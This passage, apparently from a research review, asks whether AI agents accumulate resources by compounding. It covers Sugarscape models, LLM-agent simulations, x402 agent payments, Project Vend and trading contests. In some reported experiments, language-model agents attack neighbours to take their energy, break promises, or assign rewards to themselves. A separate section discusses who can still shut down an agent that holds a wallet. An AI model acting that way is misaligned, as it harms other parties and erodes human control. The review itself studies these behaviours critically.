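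The time of an agent's birth mattered most. Each society grew from a single agent, so the earliest agents gathered on nearly empty land and built up large stores before it filled. In a society that reproduced slowly, the population soon stopped growing, but inequality took more than 35,000 steps to settle because the agents had no maximum age and the earliest ones used up their stores very slowly. An early lead can therefore last a long time even if it produces no further gains.

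Location can also increase inequality. *The Emergence of Socio-Economic Structure* (2025) describes a related model in which agents' income depends on where they are. Adding a second centre of resources to the model raised the Gini coefficient from 0.80 to 0.85.

Inheritance raised inequality by a similar amount. *Death, Taxes, and Inequality* (Stevenson, 2024) again used identical agents on even land, but limited their lifespans. The Gini coefficient was 0.325 when a dead agent's sugar disappeared and 0.386 when its surviving children shared it. These experiments use different versions of the model, so we can't use them to calculate the exact shares of the original inequality due to ability, luck and inheritance. They show that much of it can arise without inheritance or differences in ability, so unequal holdings in a world like this are not evidence of an acquisitive bias.

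Inheritance also affected which agents survived. Tyson (1997), in *Artificial Societies*, quotes Epstein's explanation that inherited sugar protects agents from natural selection. With inheritance, the population's average vision ended up poorer. A deployed AI agent that inherited its predecessor's money might likewise survive despite being less capable than its rivals.

### Language models in a Sugarscape world

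In Sugarscape, every agent follows the same rule of taking the most sugar it can see. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, instead let language models choose what to do. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a 30-by-30 grid. Agents used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 from each energy source. In some experiments, agents could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

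The prompt didn't tell agents to survive or to gather energy, but it warned them that they would die if their energy ran out and listed killing another agent as a way to get more.

In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, agents looked for energy. A GPT-4.1 agent on its own collected nearly 3,000 units of it in 200 steps. When reproduction was allowed, GPT-4o-mini agents multiplied exponentially. Most reproduced once they had about 150 units, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first.

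To test behaviour under scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. They repeated the test with an added sentence in which they told the agents they were players in a simulation game. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
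| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between its two attack rates about 8% of the time.

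Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but the attacks are much weaker evidence of a bias towards accumulating resources. An agent with 20 units of energy and no energy source can survive for only about 20 more steps, so it has an immediate use for its neighbour's energy. A better test of accumulation is whether agents keep gathering when they already have plenty. In a separate experiment with a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed still once they had abundant energy and could no longer reproduce. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, but they may not have been looking for more energy.

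A selfish disposition can even reduce what agents hold. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of Sugarscape in which agents need both sugar and spice, so most must trade to survive. They gave two populations of 100 agents the same prompt describing them as self-interested exploiters. One population used an unmodified model, and the other the same model after training on cooperative reasoning from a different game.

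The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified agents. They also held about 145 units on average when they died, compared with 48 for the unmodified agents. Both populations started with about 130 units per agent. In this setting, greed would correspond to a negative δ. But Hsing and colleagues compared whole populations, so their result does not show how a single exploiter would fare among cooperative agents.

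### A town where agents kept their money

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, built a more detailed economy, set in the Lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. One hundred language-model agents worked shifts and bought food in a town with 762 businesses. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The researchers analysed 91 runs, which advanced in hourly steps. The total amount of money changed only through recorded flows to and from tourists and the government.

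In nine of the runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth. After 311 hourly steps, or about 13 days, the recipients still held 96.7% of the grant. On average, they spent only 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

The experiment resembles the earlier proposal to give random agents extra money and track their lead. The recipients' lead in rupees shrank slightly, but it would have grown if the grant had compounded. The economic actions Regmi and colleagues list are buying food, setting prices, working shifts and paying other agents. None of these lets an agent earn more in proportion to its savings.

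The agents were hoarding, which concentrates resources much more slowly than compounding does. Suppose 1,000 agents start with 100 units each and earn 1 unit per cycle from outside customers. If 999 spend their earnings and one keeps them, the hoarder's budget at first grows by 1% per cycle, the same as the standard biased agent's edge. After 690 cycles, the hoarder has 0.8% of the total, while a compounding agent with δ = 0.01 would by then have half. The hoarder would need almost 100,000 cycles to reach half.

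Inequality in the town was high, but most of it came from the starting balances. The table shows how closely agents' final wealth ranks matched their starting ranks in runs without a grant. Randomly reshuffling the ranks would move 80% of agents to a different fifth of the wealth distribution.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation with starting wealth | Agents that changed fifth | Share held by the richest 10% |
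|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.96 | 21% | 58% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.83 | 45% | 54% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.75 | 46% | 51% |

Wealth became slightly less concentrated over the 26-week run, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.674 to 0.643, but this was a single run and another might have gone differently. The change in ranks is better supported, because ranks persisted less in every 12-week run than in any two-week run. A short study would have missed this movement, and anyone monitoring deployed agents faces the same problem.

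Money built up in business accounts. When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but total wages were only 3% higher, a difference consistent with chance. Business owners changed just 0.3% of menu prices. Total holdings in business accounts were about 50% higher, but the Gini coefficient for agents' personal balances stayed at 0.67 because those balances did not include this money.

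Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B. Replacing it with gpt-oss-20b raised the Gini coefficient by 5.8% and lowered median wealth by 23%. The gpt-oss-20b agents also failed at economic actions more than twice as often, so mistakes may explain part of the difference. Removing agents' memory had no detectable effect in six matched pairs of runs.

### Loans, promises and control over work

In Zhang and Shang's small worlds, holdings affected later earnings more directly. Each of the six agents started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its language model. An agent could use its energy to keep solving the puzzles that supplied more. But there were only three puzzles a day, worth 70 units in total, so a large reserve couldn't add much to its income.

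In a trial world without puzzles, agents sent 83 messages but transferred no energy. In the twelve main worlds, where agents could earn energy, they made 86 transfers, although two of those worlds had none. Some transfers kept agents alive. Of the 34 sent to agents with too little energy for the next daily charge, 32 gave them enough to meet it.

Zhang and Shang also confirmed 20 loans and eight completed exchanges of votes for access to puzzles across all 24 worlds with puzzles. Agents made 54 promises of access and kept 15. Only two of the other 39 were clear breaches. In the rest, the agent that made the promise often had no chance to keep it, for example because it lost the election.

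Giving the elected agent control of the puzzles increased inequality, and elected agents assigned more puzzles to themselves. However, no agent accumulated much. In the twelve main worlds, agents started with 2,736 units in total and earned only 944 more. On average, they survived for less than half of the 25 days. Dead agents count as having no energy, so the measured inequality partly reflects who survived longest.

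In four other worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents there made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matched worlds, but they competed more often for the job of assigning puzzles. They may have wanted control for its own sake, or they may have wanted to solve puzzles, since language models learn to complete tasks during training.

### Reinvestment, copying and time

None of these studies lets an agent with ten times the budget earn about ten times as much, so even an agent with a strong bias toward acquiring resources would have little opportunity to compound its gains. Market experiments come closer to offering that opportunity because agents can reinvest their winnings.

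Copying could allow compounding even where stored resources earn nothing. In Sugarscape, stored sugar produces no more sugar, but a child gathers its own and may later have children. When Stevenson allowed reproductive traits to evolve, selection strongly favoured fast reproduction. Total wealth then fell to the lowest level of any of his societies, because agents multiplied instead of building up stores. A lineage could grow this way without any member becoming rich. Masumori and Ikegami's agents could also reproduce, but in later experiments the researchers capped the population at 60 to prevent runaway growth and force agents to interact. They did not compare different families' holdings.

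Most runs were also too short to reveal a small bias. With daily cycles, the standard δ of 0.01 would put an agent 28% ahead of a typical rival after Zhang and Shang's 25 days. With σ = 0.1, one standard deviation of good luck over the same period would put it 65% ahead. After 26 weeks, the bias would give the agent six times as much as a typical rival, but still only about 0.6% of the total among 1,000 agents.

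## Experiments with language-model agents in markets and networks

Some experiments place language models in markets where winnings from one round fund bets in the next, and others place them in networks where agents choose whom to work with. Inequality appeared quickly in most of these experiments, but only one gives clear evidence that compounding caused it.

### Reinvested winnings

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* describes a market with three bettors, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. In each round they bet on the results of three hidden coin flips, and those who bet on the right combination split the pool in proportion to their bets. Each agent saw its own reading of the same flip, which was always right for one agent, wrong 10% of the time for another, and wrong 25% of the time for the third. The market ran for 40 rounds, and the researcher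 repeated it five times.

The theory behind this design goes back to John Kelly, who showed in 1956 how fast a bettor with private information can grow its wealth. In a market like this one, a Kelly bettor divides all its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. An agent with a 90% reliable reading puts 90% of its money on the side it read and 10% on the other. If it put everything on the more likely side, it would win more when right, but it would lose all its money the first time its reading was wrong.

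Suppose that an agent has put a fraction b of its money on the outcome that occurs, and that a fraction B of everyone's money is on that outcome. Its money grows by a factor of b/B, so its logarithmic growth for the round is

ln b − ln B.

B is the same for everyone and cancels when we subtract one agent's growth from another's. If agents bet according to the true probabilities, the average of ln b rises by one for each extra unit of information. The result is called the gap law:

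G₁ − G₂ = I₁ − I₂,

where G is an agent's average logarithmic growth per round and I is the information in its signal. The unit of information here is the nat, and a fair coin flip contains ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The perfect reading is therefore worth 0.693 nats, while the readings with 10% and 25% errors are worth 0.368 and 0.131.

The best reading gives an agent 0.325 nats more growth per round than the second best. Over 40 rounds the difference is 13 nats, so if the agents start equal, the best-informed one should typically end up with e^13, or about 440,000, times as much money as its nearest rival. We can check this by counting the second agent's errors, typically four in 40 flips. The ratio of its money to the leader's is multiplied by 0.9 in each of the 36 rounds it reads correctly and by 0.1 in each of the four it misreads, and 0.9^36 × 0.1^4 is about 1/440,000.

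A gap of 0.325 nats corresponds to a δ of 0.325 per cycle, more than 30 times the standard value. If luck played no part, an agent with this edge would need about 21 rounds to grow from 0.1% of the total to half.

The best-informed agent finished with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs, according to the shares listed for each run. The paper's abstract gives the count as four out of five, which is the number of runs in which all three agents finished in the predicted order. In the remaining run, the other two agents tied at zero.

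These final shares do not confirm the factor of 440,000, because the best-informed agent would end up with everything whether the others followed the Kelly rule or bet everything on what they read. A Kelly bettor keeps some money on every outcome it thinks possible, so its wealth never reaches exactly zero, and the zeros may reflect rounding. But the less informed agents may also have bet everything each round. An agent that does this with a 10% error rate has only a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 rounds without a mistake, so nearly all such agents would go bankrupt.

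In a separate test of the gap law, the researcher asked agents to state probabilities for four arrangements of signals, then calculated how bets based on those probabilities would perform. The largest deviation from the law was 0.046 nats per round, just within the limit of 0.05 that the researcher had set in advance. Over 40 rounds, a deviation of that size would change the ratio between two agents' holdings by a factor of about six. Both sides of the comparison come from the same stated probabilities, and they match automatically if those probabilities are correct. The test is therefore good evidence that the model interprets its signals accurately, but weaker evidence that it bets accordingly.

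In a second market, two of the three agents received identical readings and should have finished with equal amounts of money. They did so in only two of the five runs. In two others, they split their combined money 75 to 25 and 62.5 to 37.5, and the fifth run had no score because nobody had bet on the outcome of one round. The paper attributes the unequal results to bets that wiped out one copy, but both copies still have money in the shares it lists. Whatever the cause, copies of one model with the same information can end up with very unequal amounts of money within 40 rounds.

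An acquisitive bias would hurt an agent in this market. Every agent already bets all its money each round, so a greedier agent could only bet more boldly than its information justifies, which would lower its long-run growth and make its δ negative.

The study also measured what agents would gain by sharing information. Sharing would not make two agents grow faster if they had read the same flip, because together they knew no more than either did alone. Two agents that had read different flips knew twice as much together as either did alone. In one designed case, two readings gave no information separately but 0.621 nats together, because the answer depended on whether they matched. Copies would therefore benefit from sharing only if they had seen different things, and their combined information could not exceed the 2.079 nats in all three flips.

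### Reinvestment or skill

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) had 20 different models compete as retailers, whereas the bettors were copies of one model and differed only in what they knew. Each retailer started with 22,500 units of money. In each of six steps, the retailers bid for a limited supply of goods, then set prices and wrote advertising slogans. The slogans affected which retailers a buyer noticed, and the buyer chose the cheapest of those with stock. The results are averages over ten runs.

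The Gini coefficient for wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the combined share of the four largest retailers rose from 23% to 33%, compared with 20% under equal division. The published Herfindahl index stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, but adding each model's average profit to its starting money gives about 0.055, close to the minimum of 0.05 for 20 holders. The published index may therefore measure sales instead of wealth. By the same calculation, the richest retailer held about 10% of all money, so no retailer came close to dominating.

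Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the most, with an average profit of 36,589, while 13 of the 20 models earned less than 2,500. This is similar to the results of early negotiation studies cited by Tomašev and colleagues, in which more capable assistants got better deals. One model earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid, so some of the inequality arose because models failed to follow the required format.

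Zheng and colleagues describe the retailers' success as self-reinforcing, because early winners had more money for later bids and early losers ran short. Their figures give some reason to doubt that the losers ran short. The least successful model lost only 58 units on average, so it still had nearly all of its starting money, as cash or stock. It probably had little stock, because 98.5% of attempts to buy from it failed for lack of goods. The other 12 low earners had similar problems. These models seem to have been bad at winning auctions, not short of money.

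A skilled retailer would earn more in every step even if all budgets returned to 22,500 each time. To separate skill from compounding, the researchers could have compared the original runs with runs that reset budgets, or given extra money to randomly chosen retailers. The market also limited compounding because the supply of goods was worth 300,000 at base prices in every step, however rich the retailers became. A retailer with ten times the budget could not keep buying ten times as much.

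### Concentration from shared preferences

Agents can concentrate their business on one supplier before anyone has earlier gains to build on. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market with 50 language-model agents as shippers and 20 trucking companies as carriers. Every day for 30 days, each shipper had one load to send and ranked three carriers by price, customer rating, size and specialty. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with enough free capacity. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices.

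On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The shippers had no past dealings with any carrier and could not see one another's choices, so no feedback had influenced them. In runs with the same set of carriers, agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini all had the same favourite. In one set, it was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. The agents agreed because they judged the same information in similar ways.

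The top three carriers' share of first choices then fell from an average of 79% to 42% by the end of the month, compared with 18% if shippers chose at random. In one run, the first-day favourite's share dropped from 74% to about 12%, and its price reached the maximum the market allowed. Carriers with few or no ratings picked up the loads it refused. One of them had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads over the month and finished with a rating of 0.84. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond a fifth as fast, the favourite lost business more slowly but ended with about the same share, so limited capacity mattered more than price.

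Reputation could have created compounding in this market, because only carriers that got work received new reviews. To test this, Ezaki and colleagues froze all ratings at their starting values in some runs. The top three carriers' final share averaged 43% with frozen ratings and 46% with live ones. They found no sign that reputation was a major cause of concentration, though with ten runs per condition they could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points.

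In other runs, simple programs replaced the language models. Programs that favoured carriers with more past business, as in preferential attachment, produced little more concentration than random choice. Programs that all ranked carriers by the same fixed formula produced so much concentration that only 23% of loads were matched with a carrier when all 20 carriers were on the list. Over 30 days, agreement about which carrier was best contributed much more to concentration than past success did.

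Shippers concentrated their choices more when they saw more carriers. The top three carriers' final share was between 26% and 31% when GPT agents chose from random lists of ten or fewer carriers, and 43% when they saw all 20. One reason is that longer lists overlap more, so more shippers see the same favourite. The share reached 51% for Gemini agents but never rose above 31% for Claude agents.

Telling shippers how much capacity each carrier had left that day reduced the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29%. (Ezaki and colleagues report a reduction of 17 percentage points in their results but 15 in their discussion, and the averages support the first figure.) Shippers could then avoid full carriers instead of having their loads refused, and their average gain per load roughly doubled. Mixing GPT, Claude and Gemini agents had no clear effect, probably because they favoured the same carrier.

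Showing shippers each carrier's recent popularity also made no clear difference. In the song experiment, by contrast, language models' choices became much more unequal when they could see what others had chosen. Popularity probably added little for the shippers because they had prices and ratings to guide them.

Three features limit what can be learned about compounding from the freight market. Carriers had fixed capacities, so the first-day favourite couldn't use its revenue to buy more trucks. A carrier's reliability affected only its reviews, not whether a load arrived, so shippers lost nothing by ignoring ratings. And all 50 shippers had the same instructions apart from one line about their priorities. Ezaki and colleagues therefore regard the first-day result as an upper bound for companies that design their agents independently.

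Shared preferences can also make a whole population move at once. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* reports another experiment, in which 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 were placed on a line of 16 positions. One position offered the highest ordinary reward, and another paid a bonus. In all 24 runs where the bonus exceeded the highest ordinary reward, every agent moved to the bonus position. In the other 48 runs, the agents usually gathered near the highest ordinary reward, but a few populations went to the bonus position when the two payments were similar. Small changes in either payment usually had no effect or moved everyone. This result depends partly on the rules, because agents also earned money for being near one another.

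### Who gets seen

In the freight market, the length of the list affected how concentrated shippers' choices were. Experiments on partner choice have a similar complication, because their designers decide which potential partners an agent sees.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied networks of 100 agents in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*. The agents were of two types, which differed in the underlying model, the role described in their instructions, or both. One agent wrote a paragraph to persuade another to work with it. The second agent then decided how much text, how many rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to give the partnership. The agents' tasks were answering questions from scattered evidence and debating.

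The researchers measured the influence of each type of agent as the communication it sent divided by the communication it received. When the types differed only in their models, the stronger model usually became more influential. But agents told to explain answers became more influential than agents told to check them when both used the same model, and usually even when the explainers used a weaker one. An agent's influence in such a network therefore doesn't reliably indicate its ability.

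The protocol itself contributes to these gaps. A central program decides which agents meet, and it chooses a type with probability

(type's past communication + c × type's number of agents) / (the same sum for all agents),

where c is a constant that keeps little-used agents visible. A type with more past communication therefore gets more chances to form new partnerships, even if the agents judge every proposal alike. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge this and justify it by noting that real agents can consider only a few partners at a time. To find out how much of the gap comes from the agents' own choices, one would need a comparison in which both types appeared equally often.

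Once the same program has chosen a type, it picks one of that type's agents at random, so a well-connected agent is no more likely to be picked than an isolated one of the same type. The researchers observe that some agents nevertheless gained many more connections than they would in a standard random network. But older agents had more time to gain connections, which would produce some inequality even if no agent favoured popular partners.

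Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that each type's share of all communication settles at one stable value, whatever its starting share. The proof assumes that the average dynamics have a single stable balance, which they show is guaranteed when c is large enough. Their equations imply that each share settles strictly between 0% and 100% if both types keep joining and agents accept some partnerships with each, because even a type with no past communication would get chances to form partnerships. This resembles the two-type network model, in which newcomers kept a favoured type from taking everything. The result applies to types, so it could describe competition between two lineages, but it does not rule out one agent becoming dominant within its type.

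Other network experiments have similar limits. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million decisions from four language models and found that the models consistently preferred well-connected partners. Each newcomer to a growing network saw a random list of 10 or 50 members and chose two, three or five of them. The list gave each member's number of connections, and in the simplest version the only other information was an arbitrary name. The models therefore had little other basis for choosing, and they might rely less on popularity if they also knew how useful each member was.

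The short lists also prevented any member from becoming a dominant hub. In a network of 1,500, a given member appears on only 0.7% of lists of ten. Even if every newcomer that saw a founding member chose it, that member would average only about 60 connections once the network reached full size, or about 220 with lists of 50. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert added personal traits such as political orientation or religious practice, the networks also split into groups of similar members.

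Inequality can arise even among identical agents. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) analysed more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents that worked together on coding, planning and reasoning tasks. Although all agents in a group used the same model, instructions and tools, a few did much of the work, and this concentration increased with group size. Statements that attracted early responses went on to attract many more.

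The number of events, such as revisions or objections, that followed from a statement had a Pareto tail with α between 1 and 2, up to a cutoff at large sizes. Venkatesh and Cui found this tail under several communication structures, including ones without a built-in centre, and consider it consistent with preferential attachment. However, a statement could also attract many responses because it concerned a difficult or important part of the task. The agents that did most of the work gained no money, compute or permissions from it, so the inequality was in contributions rather than holdings.

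### Separating the causes

In the betting market, compounding turned the best-informed agent's advantage into control of nearly all the money. We calculate that if all three agents had started every round with equal money, bet as Kelly bettors and made independent errors, the best-informed agent would have won about 42% of the pool on average. When gains carried over from one round to the next, it ended up with at least 99.9%.

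| Experiment | What could carry over | What happens without it | Most likely cause of inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | Money | Best-informed agent wins about 42% instead of 99.9% | Compounding of better information |
| *Market-Bench* | Money | Unknown | Mostly skill at winning auctions |
| Freight market | Ratings | Top three carriers' share is 43% instead of 46% | Shared preferences |
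| Partner choice | Visibility | Unknown | Assigned roles, model strength and the rule for showing partners |

The betting market is also the most artificial of the four. Agents had no wages or other outside income, no new agents joined, and every agent had to risk all its money in every round. Most deployed agents are paid for their work, and few would have to reinvest everything at once.

None of these experiments tests a slight acquisitive bias. In a market as volatile as this one, luck would hide a δ of 0.01. If two agents each had separate readings with 10% errors, one standard deviation of luck would change the ratio of their holdings by a factor of more than 300 over 40 rounds, while the bias would change it by a factor of 1.5. Detecting the bias at two standard deviations would take about 35,000 rounds, which could be divided among many short markets. At the betting study's average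 price of about 0.3 cents per model call, this would cost a few hundred dollars.

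## Records of deployed agents that hold or spend money

Some deployed agents handle real money, but the sums on public record are small. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents of the investment service Giza managed $6.9 million for their users in late 2025, or roughly $230 per agent. Most public records cover payments, sales or trades, and few track an agent's balance long enough to show whether holding more helped it gain more.

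### Wallets and machine payments

An agent wallet is software that lets an agent sign payments with a private key. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, records how much money belongs to each key. Anyone who has the key can spend the money.

Many wallets pay through x402, a protocol from the crypto company Coinbase that builds payment into an ordinary web request. When an agent requests data, the server returns the error code 402 and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation. A company acting as a facilitator checks the signature, sends the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. No person approves the individual payment. A rival protocol from Stripe and Tempo lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each, as Dune explains.

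Several parties can still stop the agent. Its operator can shut down the computer it runs on, and a wallet company that keeps the key can refuse to sign its transactions. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, a token tied to the dollar, and its issuer, Circle, can freeze it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore reject the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a review for IC3, an academic consortium that studies cryptocurrencies, they conclude that a wallet only automates payment and does not protect the agent from being shut down.

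### How much of the traffic comes from agents

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) analysed x402 payments on three blockchains for the analytics firm TRM Labs. Since May 2025, known facilitators had settled 198.9 million payments worth about $52.7 million, an average of 26 cents. Hodge then removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

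A scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical records, so Hodge used two tests to bound the agents' share. The looser one counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers who met the stricter test accounted for 0.6% of the screened money, about $150,000 over 16 months, and those who met the looser test accounted for 7.5%, about $1.9 million. Hodge's separate estimate of $5,000 to $11,000 a month is consistent with the stricter test's result.

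Even the looser test may miss a lot. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimates that payments above $1 make up 95% of the value sent through x402 on Base, the main blockchain for these payments, according to crypto.news. A test that excludes payers averaging more than a dollar would exclude most of that money, whether or not agents sent it. Hodge also acknowledges that an agent repeatedly buying one service at a fixed price would look like a script. The data leave out anything agents spend by card or through less visible protocols.

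Other monthly figures are much higher, mainly because they count different things. OpenZeppelin (2026) totals everything sent through x402. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* reports lower figures from Noah Levine, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who removed wash trades, in which a party pays itself to fake business. Bitquery counts every USDC payment made with a signed authorisation, including transfers to exchanges.

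| What the figure covers | Source | Value in about a month |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC payments by signed authorisation | Bitquery | $2.59 billion |
| All x402 payments, as first reported | OpenZeppelin | $24 million |
| Agent payments, before removing wash trades | Blockport | $3 million |
| Agent payments, after removing wash trades | Blockport | $1.6 million |
| Payments that look like an agent's | Hodge | $5,000 to $11,000 |

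In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within groups that shared a source of funds or had other signs of a common origin. The remaining 15% went outside these groups. Ling and colleagues estimated that independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that outsiders demonstrably paid to sellers in a public catalogue.

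HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* says that the company t54 has processed more than 20 million transactions initiated by AI agents. Ling and colleagues trace 29.5 million payments to a group of wallets that includes t54's, but find that 0.9% of them went to anyone outside the group. They do not call the other payments fraudulent, since a company that keeps wallets for its customers could produce a similar pattern.

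Payments were highly concentrated, with Gini coefficients above 0.98 for both payers and recipients. The top 112 payers made more than half of all payments, and grouping wallets by their apparent operator reduces that number to three. These figures measure money passing through wallets rather than money kept in them. In one group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million tiny payments to a central address. The address received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. Its payment record looks like that of a large and successful holder, but the funder was mostly recycling its own money.

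### An agent that ran a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while staff from the testing company Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Its largest loss came from metal cubes that Claudius bought in bulk and sold for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

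In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Losing weeks became rare, and the business spread to New York and London. The shop could reinvest revenue in more stock. But Anthropic opened the new sites because employees elsewhere felt left out, not because the shop had more money. A person also had to approve purchases, and the customers were mostly the staff of one company. According to the instructions reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, the original machine had room for only about ten items per slot, so extra cash could do little to increase sales there.

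If Claudius had any bias, it was against acquiring resources. The chief executive agent refused more than 100 of its requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or at least 800. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The staff were also trying to exploit the shop, so ordinary customers might have extracted less. Estimating δ from these concessions would require a second shop, run by a less generous agent, for comparison.

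### Trading contests

In the Alpha Arena contest, the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human input. The models had the same instructions and market data. The table lists their final balances, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
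| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at more than 62%. Together the models lost about 30% of their money.

Winnings stayed in each account, so a model that was ahead could place larger trades, which magnified both gains and losses. The early leads did not grow. After nine days DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. DeepSeek then lost 52% and Qwen lost 32%, though they still finished in the top two places. If DeepSeek had set its winnings aside on the ninth day and lost the same percentage of its original $10,000, it would have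 finished with about $16,800 instead of $10,489.

The spread of the final balances gives a rough estimate of daily volatility, σ. If the models were equally skilled and their luck was independent from day to day, σ was about 0.11, close to the 0.1 per cycle in the worked examples. With only six models, the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.27. If the models differed in skill, the true σ would be lower.

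Returns varied much less in a longer contest, six weeks of live trading run by the University of Hong Kong. Qwen gained nearly 10%, and DeepSeek had the worst result, a loss of 15.1%. The results cover ten model families. If each family entered one model and there were 30 trading days, the gap between the best and worst returns suggests a σ of only about 0.015 per day. That gap is less than 0.9% a day in log terms, so no model outgrew another by the standard δ of 1% per daily cycle.

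Luck alone could concentrate resources faster when σ is higher. By Peters and Adamou's formula, the luckiest of 1,000 equal traders would begin to dominate after about three years at Alpha Arena's volatility and after more than two centuries at the Hong Kong contest's.

Neither contest isolates a bias towards acquiring money. Alpha Arena instructed every model to maximise profit, so an unusually strong bias had no obvious way to appear except as greater risk-taking. Trading more often did not help in the Hong Kong contest, where DeepSeek made more than 1,000 trades and came last.

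### Treasuries that token buyers paid for

The largest sums belong to crypto projects that sell a token to the public and present an AI agent as the manager of a common fund, or treasury. Among the ten projects that Yu and colleagues compare, the largest treasury, held by ai16z (later renamed Eliza), peaked at $23 million, and the next largest peaked at $1.4 million.

This lead is poor evidence of compounding by an agent. Buyers of the token supplied the treasury's starting capital. Its main holdings included ai16z's own token, so its value rose with enthusiasm for the project. For nearly all the projects, the treasury peaked after the token's price did. It is also unclear how much the agents did. Public records show each trade but not whether software or a person started it, and developers told Yu and colleagues that advanced autonomous trading was rare. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following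 Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) also objects that researchers have measured the market for agents' tokens but not how well the agents trade.

By the end of November 2025, ai16z managed only about $139,000. Yet Yu and colleagues credit 11 treasuries, including this one, with a combined profit of $34.3 million as of February 2026. Their method may explain part of the difference. They infer trades from changes in daily balances, so they count a withdrawal as a sale at that day's price. If an owner withdrew tokens, the profit would stay in the record after the agent had lost control of the money.

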